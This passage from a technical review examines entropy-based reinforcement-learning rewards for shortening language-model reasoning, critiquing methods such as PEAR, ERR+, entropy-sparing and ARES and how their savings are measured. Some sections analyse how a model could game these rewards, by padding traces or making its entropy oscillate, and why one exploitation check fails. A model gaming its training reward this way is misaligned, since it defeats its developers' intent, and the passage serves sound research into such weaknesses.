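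*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often shortens responses even without an entropy term, especially early in training. A response that reaches the length limit is also likely to count as wrong, so rewarding correctness can discourage very long traces. Xiong and colleagues did not train a model on correctness alone, so they can't tell how much of the saving comes from these effects. It is probably less than half, because ordinary GRPO made responses longer on three of four models in the *ERR+* experiments.

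### A falling envelope with a length term

Wei and colleagues also reward a fall in entropy, but they add length to the reward explicitly. For each step, they take the highest entropy from that step to the end of the trace. To get the score, they average these values, divide by the logarithm of 20 and subtract the result from 1. A late spike raises the value for every earlier step, so the score is high only if entropy falls early and then stays low.

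This score also rewards padding. A trace whose entropy drops from 0.5 nats to 0.1 and then ends scores 0.90, and adding nine more steps at 0.1 raises the score to 0.95. Wei and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a factor based on the response's length relative to other responses to the same question. A response one standard deviation shorter than average gets about 5% more, and one that is one standard deviation longer gets about 5% less. If the two traces in the example differ in length by two standard deviations, the factor outweighs the benefit of padding. It would not if entropy dropped from 2 nats to 0, because padding would then raise the score from 0.67 to 0.94.

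### ERR+ and the resolution of uncertainty

*ERR+* trains in two phases, the first with an entropy reward and the second with a length reward. It works on single tokens and defines entropy relief at token $t$ of the thinking phase as

$$r_t = \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - \epsilon,\ 0)$$

where $\epsilon = 0.01$ removes tiny fluctuations. Only drops count, and a rise costs nothing. The score for a response is the total relief divided by a slowly growing function of its length:

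$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_t r_t}{\log(T_k + 1)}$$

Here $T_k$ is the position of the end-of-thinking marker. In the first phase, a correct answer receives a reward of $1 + 0.3 \times \text{ERR}$, capped at 1.5. A wrong answer receives 0.1 and an unreadable one receives 0.

The reward is meant to leave the model free to explore while encouraging it to resolve its uncertainty. But a model can earn more if its entropy keeps rising and falling than if it falls once. A single fall from 2 nats to 0 gives a total relief of about 2, while 50 swings between 1 and 0 give almost 50. Dividing by the logarithm of the trace length barely limits this, because doubling a trace from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 raises the divisor by only 10%.

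The researchers checked whether the model had learned to exploit this by comparing total rises in entropy with total drops, and found a ratio of about 1.0 throughout training. This ratio can't be used to detect exploitation, because the two totals can differ only by the gap between the first and last entropies, apart from tiny changes. With about 281 nats of drops per response, the ratio has to be near 1 whatever the model does.

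The reported number of switches between rising and falling entropy also fell, from 1,013 per response after ordinary GRPO to 610 after both phases. But responses became shorter by about the same proportion, so there were roughly 45 switches per 100 tokens in both cases. The slight fall in average entropy and the rise in accuracy are better evidence against reward exploitation.

At 1,600 thinking tokens, a correct response reaches the reward cap of 1.5 with about 12 nats of total relief, and the measured total was more than 20 times that. Even before training, the model's responses contained more than enough entropy drops to reach the cap. The reward as printed would therefore give every correct response 1.5, and the first phase would be the same as rewarding correctness alone.

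The code probably scales the score in some way that the paper leaves out. Under the published formula, dividing by the square root of the length or by its logarithm would leave almost every correct response at the cap, so the two versions should give similar results. In the ablations, however, the logarithm gave 68.4% accuracy, while the square root gave 53.3% and used 2,000 fewer tokens.

The second phase adjusts rewards by length instead of entropy. It measures how many standard deviations a response's length is from the average for its question, which accounts for the question's difficulty. Short responses gain up to 0.3 in reward if they are correct, and long responses lose up to 0.3 whether or not they are correct.

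### Results of ERR+

Training used the GSM8K problems with eight responses to each. These are averages over five benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 6,818 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 64.2% | 7,240 |
| Phase 1 only (entropy) | 66.8% | 6,625 |
| Phase 2 only (length) | 62.9% | 5,465 |
| Both at the same time | 62.6% | 6,459 |
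| Phase 1, then phase 2 | 68.4% | 5,450 |

The entropy phase shortens responses by only 3% compared with the original model. The length phase does nearly all the shortening, and it reaches the same length without the entropy phase. The entropy phase seems to improve accuracy, since the full method scores 5.5 points higher than the length phase alone.

The 68.4% figure is the best of four runs. The four runs averaged 66.1% with 5,794 tokens, which is less accurate than the result reported for the entropy phase alone. The experiments also lack the most useful control, ordinary GRPO followed by the length phase. If that control did equally well, the benefit would come from training on correctness before shortening rather than from entropy.

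*ERR+* uses a theorem to justify running the phases in sequence. It argues that early pressure for brevity removes the uncertain passages that come before large drops in entropy, so the two rewards conflict until the model has learned to resolve its uncertainty. The proof assumes that removing such a passage reduces the next drop by a fixed amount, which is most of what it sets out to show. Measurements support the argument better. The cosine similarity between the two rewards' updates, where −1 means exactly opposite, rose from −0.45 before training to −0.05 after the first phase.

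On three larger models, the method raised accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the original and saved less:

| Model | Original | GRPO | PEAR | ERR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3%, 5,744 | 81.8%, 5,687 | 78.2%, 4,492 | 84.2%, 5,193 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.0%, 6,025 | 81.7%, 6,269 | 77.2%, 5,419 | 84.0%, 5,651 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 79.2%, 5,012 | 79.4%, 5,509 | 80.0%, 4,360 | 82.5%, 4,495 |

(The paper reports averages of 4,752 and 5,451 tokens for ERR+ on the two Qwen models, but its benchmark figures give the higher numbers above.) The savings over the original models are 6% to 10%, far below those of the Entropy Trend Reward.

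### The case against average-entropy rewards

*ERR+* objects that penalizing average entropy suppresses the tokens where a model chooses between approaches, and cites evidence that reinforcement learning gains most of its benefit from those tokens. In its tests, PEAR lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 17 of 30 problems to 10, and Qwen3-8B's from 17 to 11.

They conclude that PEAR consistently reduces accuracy, but it did so only on the Qwen models. Average accuracy rose by just under a point on both DeepSeek models. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with PEAR on harder problems, its AIME score rose from 16 to 21. The objection may still hold for training on easy problems, where a model can lower its entropy without losing accuracy and may then explore too little on hard ones.

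## Applying the penalty only to some tokens or some problems

*ERR+* objected that a penalty on average entropy suppresses the tokens where a model chooses between approaches. There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning depends on those tokens. Four training methods therefore reward or penalize entropy only at certain tokens, or switch between rewarding and penalizing it depending on how difficult the question is.

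### Forking tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for about half the tokens and above 0.67 for a fifth. The researchers call this top fifth "forking tokens".

They then changed the sampling temperature separately for the forking tokens and the rest. Lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks helped, while raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense.

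The training experiment used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the term holding the model close to a reference version, loosens the upper clipping bound, and skips questions that every sampled response got right or every one got wrong. Updating only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy matched ordinary training for Qwen3-8B and beat it for larger models. The gain was 5 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at 14 billion parameters, and 8 and 11 points respectively at 32 billion. Training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse, and so did training on the top 10% or the top half.

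If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.999, training can raise that by at most 0.001, so there is almost nothing to learn. That explains why ignoring such tokens does little harm, but not why it helps. *UloRL* (2025) suggests a reason. It attributes the fall in entropy during training to repeated reinforcement of tokens the model has already mastered. When the researchers left those tokens out of training, entropy rose instead.

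None of this shows that entropy at forking tokens should stay high permanently. Training on a forking token may well lower its entropy, because the model learns which branch to take. But a penalty on average entropy penalizes forks that lead to the solution as much as forks that lead to a fourth recheck.

### Entropy collapse and exploration bonuses

Ordinary reinforcement learning already lowers entropy, often to a very low level, which researchers call entropy collapse. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Its entropy collapsed, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly and then levelled off. In another run, they added an exploration bonus that rewarded entropy only when it fell below its starting level. Accuracy kept improving and ended higher.

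They also tested calibration. Before training, the model gave correct responses clearly higher probabilities per token than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the gap was narrower. A small entropy penalty made the overconfidence worse, and a small entropy bonus made it milder. The result comes from one older 7-billion-parameter model, but the narrower gap supports the worry that training for low entropy will undermine stopping rules that rely on entropy.

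Higher entropy isn't always better, though. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training. It was between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, but −0.89 on a programming benchmark, where accuracy tended to rise as entropy fell.

Keeping entropy at a chosen level is also hard. A large bonus makes it climb rapidly and a small one does nothing, so Jin and colleagues adjusted theirs during training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that a bonus with a fixed weight is not enough to prevent collapse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) partly attributes collapse to training that treats every position alike. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that strengthening learning on high-entropy tokens often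 failed to stop the collapse, because it magnified the entropy changes at those tokens.

### Entropy-sparing

Jiang and colleagues, who had found that the last quarter of a model's reasoning added almost nothing to its accuracy, penalise uncertain tokens only when they come late in a correct response that is longer than it needed to be. Their method, entropy-sparing, changes the advantages that GRPO computes:

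1. The model writes eight responses to a question. Correct ones score +1, wrong ones −1, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages.
2. The length of the shortest correct response becomes the reference length, $T_{\text{ref}}$.
3. In each longer correct response, the software marks the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy.
4. Marked tokens beyond position $T_{\text{ref}}$ get a lower advantage. All other tokens, and all wrong responses, keep the advantage they had.

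For a marked token at position $t$ beyond the reference length, the new advantage works out as

$$\tilde A_{i,t} = A_i - \beta\,\eta_i \ln\frac{t}{T_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $\beta$ is 2. The factor $\eta_i$ runs from 0 for the shortest of the overlong correct responses to 1 for the longest, in proportion to length. If there is only one, its $\eta_i$ is 1.

Suppose four of the eight responses are wrong and the correct ones are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens long. Every correct response starts with an advantage of +1, and the reference length is 1,000. If the marked tokens are spread evenly, the result is:

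| Length | $\eta$ | Marked tokens past 1,000 | Advantage of a marked token at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | none | +1 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 100 | +1 |
| 3,000 | 0.33 | 200 | +0.27 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 400 | −2.22 |

In the longest response, marked tokens have a negative advantage from about position 1,650 onwards, so training makes them less likely even though the answer was right. The other 4,600 tokens keep their advantage of +1, including 3,600 that come after the reference length, so training still reinforces most of the padding. The method depends on the marked tokens being the points where the model continues instead of finishing. If the model no longer generates "wait", it doesn't generate the text that would have followed.

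The 2,000-token response is twice as long as necessary but receives no penalty because the group contains longer ones. If the two longer responses had been wrong, its $\eta$ would have been 1 and its last marked tokens would have lost 1.39.

The method needs no explicit measure of difficulty. If at most one of the eight responses is correct, there is nothing to penalise, and if all eight are correct, the penalties are the only training signal. The pressure to shorten therefore comes mostly from questions the model usually solves, as it does with a small length penalty. Marking a fixed share of each response's tokens also keeps the penalty active as the model becomes more confident, whereas a fixed entropy cut-off would mark fewer tokens over time.

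Jiang and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models and compared them with models trained by LC-R1 and by GRPO with a plain length penalty. The first two rows average GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench. The last two average AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA and LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions:

| Model and benchmarks | Original | Plain length penalty | LC-R1 | Entropy-sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
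| 1.5B, mathematics | 64.9%, 6,467 | 62.9%, 3,123 | 63.7%, 3,130 | 68.7%, 3,048 |
| 7B, mathematics | 74.1%, 4,712 | 71.3%, 2,895 | 70.4%, 2,215 | 75.2%, 2,510 |
| 1.5B, harder or other subjects | 27.0%, 14,477 | 26.9%, 8,501 | 26.7%, 9,374 | 29.9%, 6,894 |
| 7B, harder or other subjects | 45.1%, 11,631 | 44.2%, 8,611 | 44.4%, 6,705 | 47.1%, 5,940 |

Entropy-sparing halves the length and raises average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The closest competitor on the smaller model was Laser, a length penalty that adapts to difficulty without using entropy. It scored 68.2% on the mathematics group with 3,794 tokens. Jiang and colleagues did not run Laser on the 7B model. They also did not train either model with GRPO on correctness alone, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from 1,500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning.

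### The random-token control

Unlike the developers of the average-entropy rewards, Jiang and colleagues included a random baseline. They penalised the same number of tokens but chose them at random. These are results for the 7B model on MATH-500, with the two length-based methods for comparison:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 3,917 |
| Entropy-sparing | 91.7% | 2,103 |
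| Random tokens | 88.5% | 1,734 |
| Plain length penalty | 90.7% | 2,189 |
| LC-R1 | 89.1% | 1,552 |

They conclude that entropy is more informative than a random choice. The control shows that it matters which tokens are penalised, since penalising the same number of tokens produced a quite different model. It doesn't show that entropy gives a better trade-off between length and accuracy. The control's responses are 18% shorter, and shorter responses are usually less accurate, so the two results could lie on the same trade-off curve. Weakening the random penalty until the control's responses were also about 2,100 tokens long would have settled this.

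The control is also easy to beat, and LC-R1's responses are both more accurate and shorter than the control's. Most randomly chosen tokens are the only sensible continuation, so lowering their probability may damage the writing for reasons unrelated to padding. A fairer control would penalise the first words of random sentences beyond the reference length.

Compared with the plain length penalty, which is the closest match in length, entropy-sparing is one point more accurate (five problems out of 500) and uses 4% fewer tokens. This accuracy gain is much smaller than the 3.2-point gain over the random control.

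A sensitivity test gives entropy more support. When Jiang and colleagues used entropy to mark 40% of the tokens instead of 10%, responses on the mathematics group became 18% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Choosing tokens at random also shortened responses by 18%, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The comparison is rough because the 0.9-point drop is an average over four benchmarks and the 3.2-point drop comes from one. I still read it as moderate evidence that entropy helps choose the tokens.

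### ARES: opposite pressure on easy and hard problems

Entropy-sparing can only discourage uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that correct answers to hard problems contain more high-entropy tokens than wrong ones, so they also want to encourage uncertainty where it helps. Their training method, ARES, has two stages.

The first stage fine-tunes the model on about 224,000 examples, with longer traces for harder questions. Difficulty is measured by having another model attempt each question eight times. If $p$ is the share of correct attempts, the target length is $(1-p)L(0) + pL(1)$, where $L(0)$ is the median length for questions the other model never solved and $L(1)$ is the median length for questions it always solved.

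The second stage is reinforcement learning with eight responses per question. A question is easy if at least six are correct, hard if at most two are, and medium otherwise. The software finds uncertain stretches by comparing the average entropy over a short window of tokens with the 95th percentile of single-token entropies. A window average rarely gets that high unless the model is uncertain throughout the window. During training, the software starts extra responses from these stretches and relaxes the term that keeps the model close to its reference version.

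The reward then compares the number of high-entropy tokens in a response with the average for questions of the same difficulty. Suppose that average is 20. On an easy question, a response with 30 loses reward for the 10 extra, while a response with 10 does not. On a hard question, only the response with 10 loses reward, and on a medium question both do.

The penalty in Chen and colleagues' printed formula is always zero, because its multiplier is proportional to the gap between the batch average and the target, and they define the target as that same batch average. The code probably uses a different target. The main text applies the penalty only to wrong responses, but an appendix also describes rewards and penalties for correct ones. If the main text is right, a correct 5,000-token answer to an easy question receives no penalty.

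The lengths nevertheless moved in the intended directions. These are results for the 7B model before and after the second stage:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3%, 332 | 95.7%, 279 | −16% |
| MathVista | 72.3%, 1,712 | 74.6%, 1,495 | −13% |
| MATH-500 | 93.4%, 3,012 | 95.2%, 2,258 | −25% |
| MathVerse | 52.8%, 3,575 | 56.5%, 3,198 | −11% |
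| OlympiadBench | 53.4%, 10,282 | 56.9%, 12,893 | +25% |
| AIME 2025 | 55.0%, 17,895 | 61.7%, 22,619 | +26% |

Responses got 16% longer on average across the six benchmarks, so ARES moves tokens from easy questions to hard ones but doesn't save tokens overall. On four benchmarks with images, ordinary GRPO after the first stage scored 53.4%, adding the entropy reward raised this to 55.2%, and the full method reached 55.7%. Chen and colleagues don't report response lengths by benchmark for ordinary GRPO, which might also lengthen hard answers and shorten easy ones, especially after a first stage that teaches that pattern.

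### Conditional Entropy Shaping

*Taming the Thinker* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) penalises the tokens with the highest entropy in correct responses and rewards them in wrong ones. If $a$ is the share of correct responses in the group, the method selects a fraction $0.01a$ of the tokens in a correct response and $0.01(1-a)$ of those in a wrong one. It then subtracts 0.4 times each selected token's entropy, in bits, from the advantage if the response is correct, and adds it if the response is wrong.

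Suppose three of four responses are correct and each response is 4,000 tokens long. The penalty applies to 30 tokens in each correct response, and the reward applies to 10 tokens in the wrong one. For a selected token with 2 bits of entropy, the penalty lowers the advantage from +0.58 to −0.22 in a correct response, and the reward raises it from −1.73 to −0.93 in the wrong one. Training still discourages the uncertain tokens in the wrong response, but less strongly. The reward makes training encourage such tokens mainly when all four responses are wrong, because every advantage then starts at zero.

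PEAR and the other average-entropy rewards treat entropy as a fixed score. Wei, Sun and colleagues let training change the entropy directly, so the model can benefit by sharpening its probabilities at those positions, even if its text doesn't change. During training, average entropy fell from 0.4 bits to below 0.2. Given the results of Jin and colleagues, a calibration test would have been useful, but the paper doesn't have one.

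These are averages over 12 mathematics benchmarks for the 7B DeepSeek model:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 2,583 |
| DAPO | 69.6% | 2,376 |
| DAPO with an entropy bonus everywhere | 69.3% | 2,256 |
| Conditional Entropy Shaping | 72.1% | 1,965 |
| Same, without the multipliers $a$ and $1-a$ | 69.5% | 2,462 |
| Same, with entropy as a fixed score | 69.4% | 2,539 |

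The method beats DAPO by 2.5 points with 17% fewer tokens. Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that unconditional exploration bonuses make responses longer, but when they tested such a bonus, from Cheng and colleagues, it made responses 5% shorter (third row).

The gains look fragile. Removing either component eliminates the accuracy gain, and they chose the settings by comparing five options on five of the benchmarks used to measure that gain. The comparison with DAPO also changes two things at once, because they turned off DAPO's filter, which skips questions that all responses got right or all got wrong. Accuracy on one benchmark, Minerva Math, fell from 47.9% to 42.1%. They did not test the same rule on random tokens.

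Response lengths changed in nearly the opposite way to ARES. Responses got 13% shorter on AIME 2024 and longer on four of the easiest sets, including 34% longer on the Chinese primary-school problems of CMATH. Wei, Sun and colleagues attribute the increases to the minority of questions in those sets that the original model usually failed, where they say the extra reasoning is useful. CMATH has 66 such questions out of 600. If they account for the whole increase, their answers grew by about 900 tokens on average, compared with an original average of 292 tokens across the benchmark. Accuracy on CMATH rose by 1.6 points.

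### AdaThinking-E: the entropy of one token

In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) apply entropy to a single decision. Their model answers questions about documents and charts, and its first token selects either a reasoning trace or a direct answer.

Ordinary GRPO failed on this model, which soon stopped reasoning on every question. Wang, Guan and colleagues blame the way GRPO averages over tokens, which gives each token of a short response more weight. They therefore train the switch token with its own reward,

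$$E = w\big[(1-\alpha)H + \alpha(1-H)\big] + p_{\text{think}} + p_{\text{direct}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the switch, which is at most 1 bit, and $\alpha$ rises from about 0.02 to nearly 1 during training, with the midpoint 40% of the way through. Early on, the reward is highest when the model is undecided, so it keeps trying both modes. Later it is highest when the model is sure. The last two terms only make sure that the first token is one of the two switches.

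The weight $w$ favours either reasoning or answering directly. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the software compares the accuracy of the two modes. If 7 of 8 reasoned answers are right and 3 of 8 direct ones are, choosing to reason gets a weight of 2 and answering directly gets 1. The software sorts each mode's accuracy into low, medium or high, and treats modes in the same tier as equal. In a tie, it favours reasoning if both are low and answering directly if both are medium. If both are high, it favours the mode that the model already uses much more often, or answering directly if there is no such preference.

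With the schedule, the model scored 26.5% on OCR-Reasoning, the hardest benchmark, compared with 23.7% when high entropy was rewarded throughout. Rewarding low entropy from the start made the model answer everything directly, and it scored only 18.7%. The entropy reward keeps both modes in use long enough for the software to compare their accuracy, but it doesn't identify which questions need reasoning.

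With the schedule, the version built on Qwen2.5-VL reasoned on 24% of ChartQA questions and 62% of OCR-Reasoning questions:

| Benchmark | Always direct | Always reasoning | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 55.2% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| OCR-Reasoning | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.5% |

The adaptive mode is slightly better than either fixed mode, but reasoning hardly matters on the first two benchmarks, so choosing the wrong mode there has little effect on the score. The version built on Qwen3-VL provides clearer evidence. On OCR-Reasoning, it scored 31.2% when it always answered directly, 49.4% when it always reasoned and 49.7% when it chose whether to reason.

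### How each method recognises an easy question

All four methods estimate difficulty by counting correct answers during training, so they need questions with checkable answers. They use entropy only to select which tokens to adjust or to keep the model exploring.

| Method | Sign that a question is easy | Responses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-sparing | A much shorter response was also correct | 8 | Penalises late uncertain tokens in the longer ones |
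| ARES | At least 6 are correct | 8 | Penalises an unusually high number of uncertain tokens |
| Conditional Entropy Shaping | A large share is correct | 4 | Penalises more tokens in correct responses |
| AdaThinking-E | Direct answers do as well as reasoned ones | 16 | Favours answering without reasoning |

The last test is the most relevant for saving tokens. If a model solves a question every time because it reasons at length, counting correct answers would label that question easy, but comparing the two modes would not.

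These samples are small, so misjudgements are common. If the model has an even chance of solving a question, ARES will label it easy 14% of the time and hard another 14%, and the two labels push training in opposite directions. Conditional Entropy Shaping uses only four responses, but it doesn't sort questions into categories, so an error changes how many tokens are adjusted but not the direction of the adjustment. If AdaThinking-E's two modes are each right half the time and the model uses each for eight responses, their accuracies will fall in different tiers about 45% of the time, and training will favour one mode by chance. Such errors partly cancel over thousands of similar questions.

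Entropy-sparing is most vulnerable to a lucky short answer. If one response guesses correctly after 300 tokens and the others need 3,000, the reference length is 300, and most of the useful reasoning in the longer responses can be penalized. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest correct response isn't always a fair reference, especially on problems near the limit of the model's ability. Lucky guesses also do the most harm on those problems, because the model has few other correct responses to learn from.

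After training, the model has to judge difficulty from the question alone, without sampling or an answer key. A model trained with one of the first three methods can still recover from a misjudgement by reasoning longer if the problem turns out to be hard. AdaThinking-E decides with its first token whether to reason, so a hard question that it sends to the direct mode gets no reasoning.

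## How length savings are measured and how far the numbers can be trusted

Researchers measure length savings against their own run of the untrained model, on benchmarks they choose. Two groups testing the same method can therefore report savings that differ by a factor of several. Their scores for the same untrained model can also differ by more than most of the gains in the previous sections.

### One method, retrained by competitors

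PEAR, the reward that penalises high average entropy in the thinking phase, is a good test case because several competing groups have retrained it. Two of them used the same token limit (16,384) and learning rate as the original:

| | Huang and colleagues (original) | Xiong and colleagues | *ERR+* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 7,473 from GSM8K | 7,000 harder ones from DeepMath-103K | 7,473 from GSM8K |
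| Batch size | 128 | 32 | 128 |
| Training steps | Not given | 207 | Not given |
| Choice of tokens in the test | Sampled, temperature 0.6 | Always the most likely | Sampled, temperature 0.6 |
| Tokens saved, Qwen3-4B | 59% | 23% | 22% |
| Tokens saved, Qwen3-8B | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| Tokens saved, DeepSeek 1.5B | 38% | – | 3% |
| Tokens saved, DeepSeek 7B | – | 40% | 13% |

Training data alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in savings. Xiong and colleagues used harder problems, but the *ERR+* team trained on the same problems as Huang and colleagues, with the same batch size, learning rate and limit, and still saved far less.

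Each group also averaged over different benchmarks, so a fairer comparison uses the three that all of them ran. These are Qwen3-4B's average tokens before and after training with PEAR:

| Benchmark | Huang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | *ERR+* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,795 → 2,695 | 5,000 → 3,800 | 4,814 → 3,636 |
| AMC 2023 | 9,234 → 4,173 | 7,600 → 6,000 | 7,704 → 5,717 |
| AIME 2024 | 16,792 → 5,685 | 11,700 → 9,900 | 11,654 → 10,081 |

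The two retrainings agree closely, while the original differs from both in each column. The original's untrained model wrote 20–44% more than it did in *ERR+*, possibly because the real token limit was higher than the stated one. This longer baseline explains only part of the gap, because the original PEAR model would still save 44–51% on these benchmarks when measured against the *ERR+* baselines.

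The rest must come from the training, most likely from its duration, which Huang and colleagues don't report. Checkpoint choice may also matter. The *ERR+* team discarded checkpoints with unusual response lengths and took the most accurate of those left. If they applied this rule to PEAR too, it would tend to reject the checkpoints whose responses had shortened the most.

Training settings can have effects this large. Xiong and colleagues used their own reward to train models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. On the same 7B DeepSeek model, their reward saved 51% of tokens at rank 16 and 71% at rank 64, with slightly higher accuracy at rank 64. Comparing two rewards at one setting each is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

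*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) provides another comparison, on the very small Qwen3-0.6B. The untrained model averaged 5,890 tokens, compared with 4,461 after ordinary GRPO, 4,240 after PEAR and 4,566 after the Entropy Trend Reward, which rewards falling entropy. All three trained models had an accuracy of about 42%. Almost all of the saving came from rewarding correct answers, and the entropy terms added very little. The researchers have a competing method, and their limit of 8,192 tokens hides some savings on long responses, but most of the other papers lack this comparison.

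The 59% is the saving in average response length when four benchmarks are weighted equally. AIME's 30 problems account for over half of that saving because the responses to them are so long. If every problem counted equally, the 1,319 grade-school problems would dominate and the saving would be 51%. Both figures are valid, but someone paying for tokens would want weights that match their own questions.

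### The untrained model scores differently in every paper

DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model is the most common test subject. Its accuracy and average length before anyone modifies it are:

| Source | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 85.0%, 4,211 | 43.3%, 11,752 | 24.2%, 11,337 |
| *ERR+* | 92.2%, 4,092 | 50.0%, 10,185 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | 92.7%, 3,917 | 53.1%, 13,107 | 48.9%, 8,079 |
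| *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | – | 55.6%, 13,313 | 38.4%, 8,637 |
| Li and colleagues | 88.2%, 3,704 | 63.3%, 15,843 | – |

The GPQA scores differ most, and the lowest is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Xiong and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, as did *Entropy Dynamics*. Jiang and colleagues write only "GPQA", which also comes in a 448-question main version and a 546-question extended one. If they used one of those, easier questions may explain some of the gap between 38.4% and 48.9%. Easier questions can't explain the gap between 24.2% and 38.4%, because both scores are on the same questions, and that gap is about four standard errors.

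Two features of Xiong and colleagues' test probably affected its results. First, they always took the most likely token. Qwen's documentation warns against this for Qwen3's thinking mode because it can cause endless repetition, and the DeepSeek model's responses were much longer in this test than in the other two papers. Second, they asked for the final answer in a box and graded it with software written for mathematics. If the model answers a multiple-choice question by boxing a concentration instead of the letter "A", that software will probably mark it wrong. The *Entropy Dynamics* prompt, by contrast, tells the model to box only the letter.

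The other rows of Xiong and colleagues' results support the second explanation. After training with the length-controlled method, the same model averaged 2,800 tokens on GPQA, far below the limit, and scored 11.6%. A model that finished its answers and picked letters at random should get about twice that score.

A low baseline makes any improvement look larger. The Entropy Trend Reward raised the 7B model from 24.2% to about 37% on GPQA Diamond and from 85.0% to 90.6% on MATH-500, but both final scores are below what other groups measured for the untrained model. The trained model does use far fewer tokens, but its accuracy gain may come largely from undoing problems in the baseline test.

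### How a token limit turns shortening into accuracy

A response that reaches the token limit usually has no final answer, so the grading software marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 problems with no token limit, but 20 of those solutions take more than 16,384 tokens. With a limit of 16,384, its measured accuracy is 40%. Shortening every response by 30% brings solutions of up to about 23,400 tokens under the limit. If 10 of the 20 are in that range, accuracy rises to 50% although the model reasons no better.

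The limit, by contrast, understates the saving. A response that shrinks from 23,000 tokens to 16,100 is 30% shorter, but the untrained model's response counts as only 16,384 tokens, so the measured saving is under 2%.

Average lengths can be used to estimate how often responses hit the token limit. Before training with the Entropy Trend Reward, Xiong and colleagues' 7B model averaged 11,337 tokens on GPQA. If the responses that finished averaged 5,000 tokens, 56% of all responses hit the limit. Their 1.5B model averaged 14,073 tokens and answered 12 of 198 questions correctly (6.1%). Under the same assumption, about 80% of its responses were cut off, and guessing on the other 20% would give a score of 5%. Training halved the 1.5B model's average length and tripled its score to 18.7%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing on every question.

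Scoring rules for unfinished responses can also differ. *ERR+* tested the same 1.5B model with the same limit on the same 198 questions, and the model averaged a similar 13,875 tokens but scored 27.8%. If unfinished responses earned nothing and half of the finished ones were right, the finished ones must have averaged about 11,900 tokens. It seems more likely that the scoring software took an answer letter from unfinished responses.

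Newer models need a higher token limit. In *Entropy Dynamics*, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solved 81% of the AIME 2025 problems and averaged 22,613 tokens, with the longest traces running to about 32,700. A limit of 16,384 would have cut off many of those solutions.

Zeng and colleagues write in their abstract that their shortened models can outperform Gemini 3.1 Pro under matched reasoning-length budgets. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, Gemini solved 3 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and averaged 2,020 tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2 solved none and averaged exactly 2,048, so every response hit the limit. Zeng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 9 and averaged 1,945 tokens, but its limit was 8,192. The average lengths were therefore similar, but only Qwen3-8B could use extra tokens on a hard problem, so the result is very weak evidence about which model reasons better.

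### Sampling noise

If a model has probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, the standard error of its measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a single run on the common benchmarks, this gives:

| Benchmark | Problems | Value of one problem | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points (at 50%) |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 | 6.3 (at 80%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.5 (at 40%) |
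| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 1.3 (at 90%) |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 0.08 | 0.7 (at 94%) |

Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this noise, because only the problems where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in their scores. If there are 9 such problems out of 30, the difference has a standard error of about 10 points. A method that lowers AIME accuracy by 10 points would then appear to match or beat the baseline about one time in six, so a single run showing no loss of accuracy is very weak evidence that a method preserves it.

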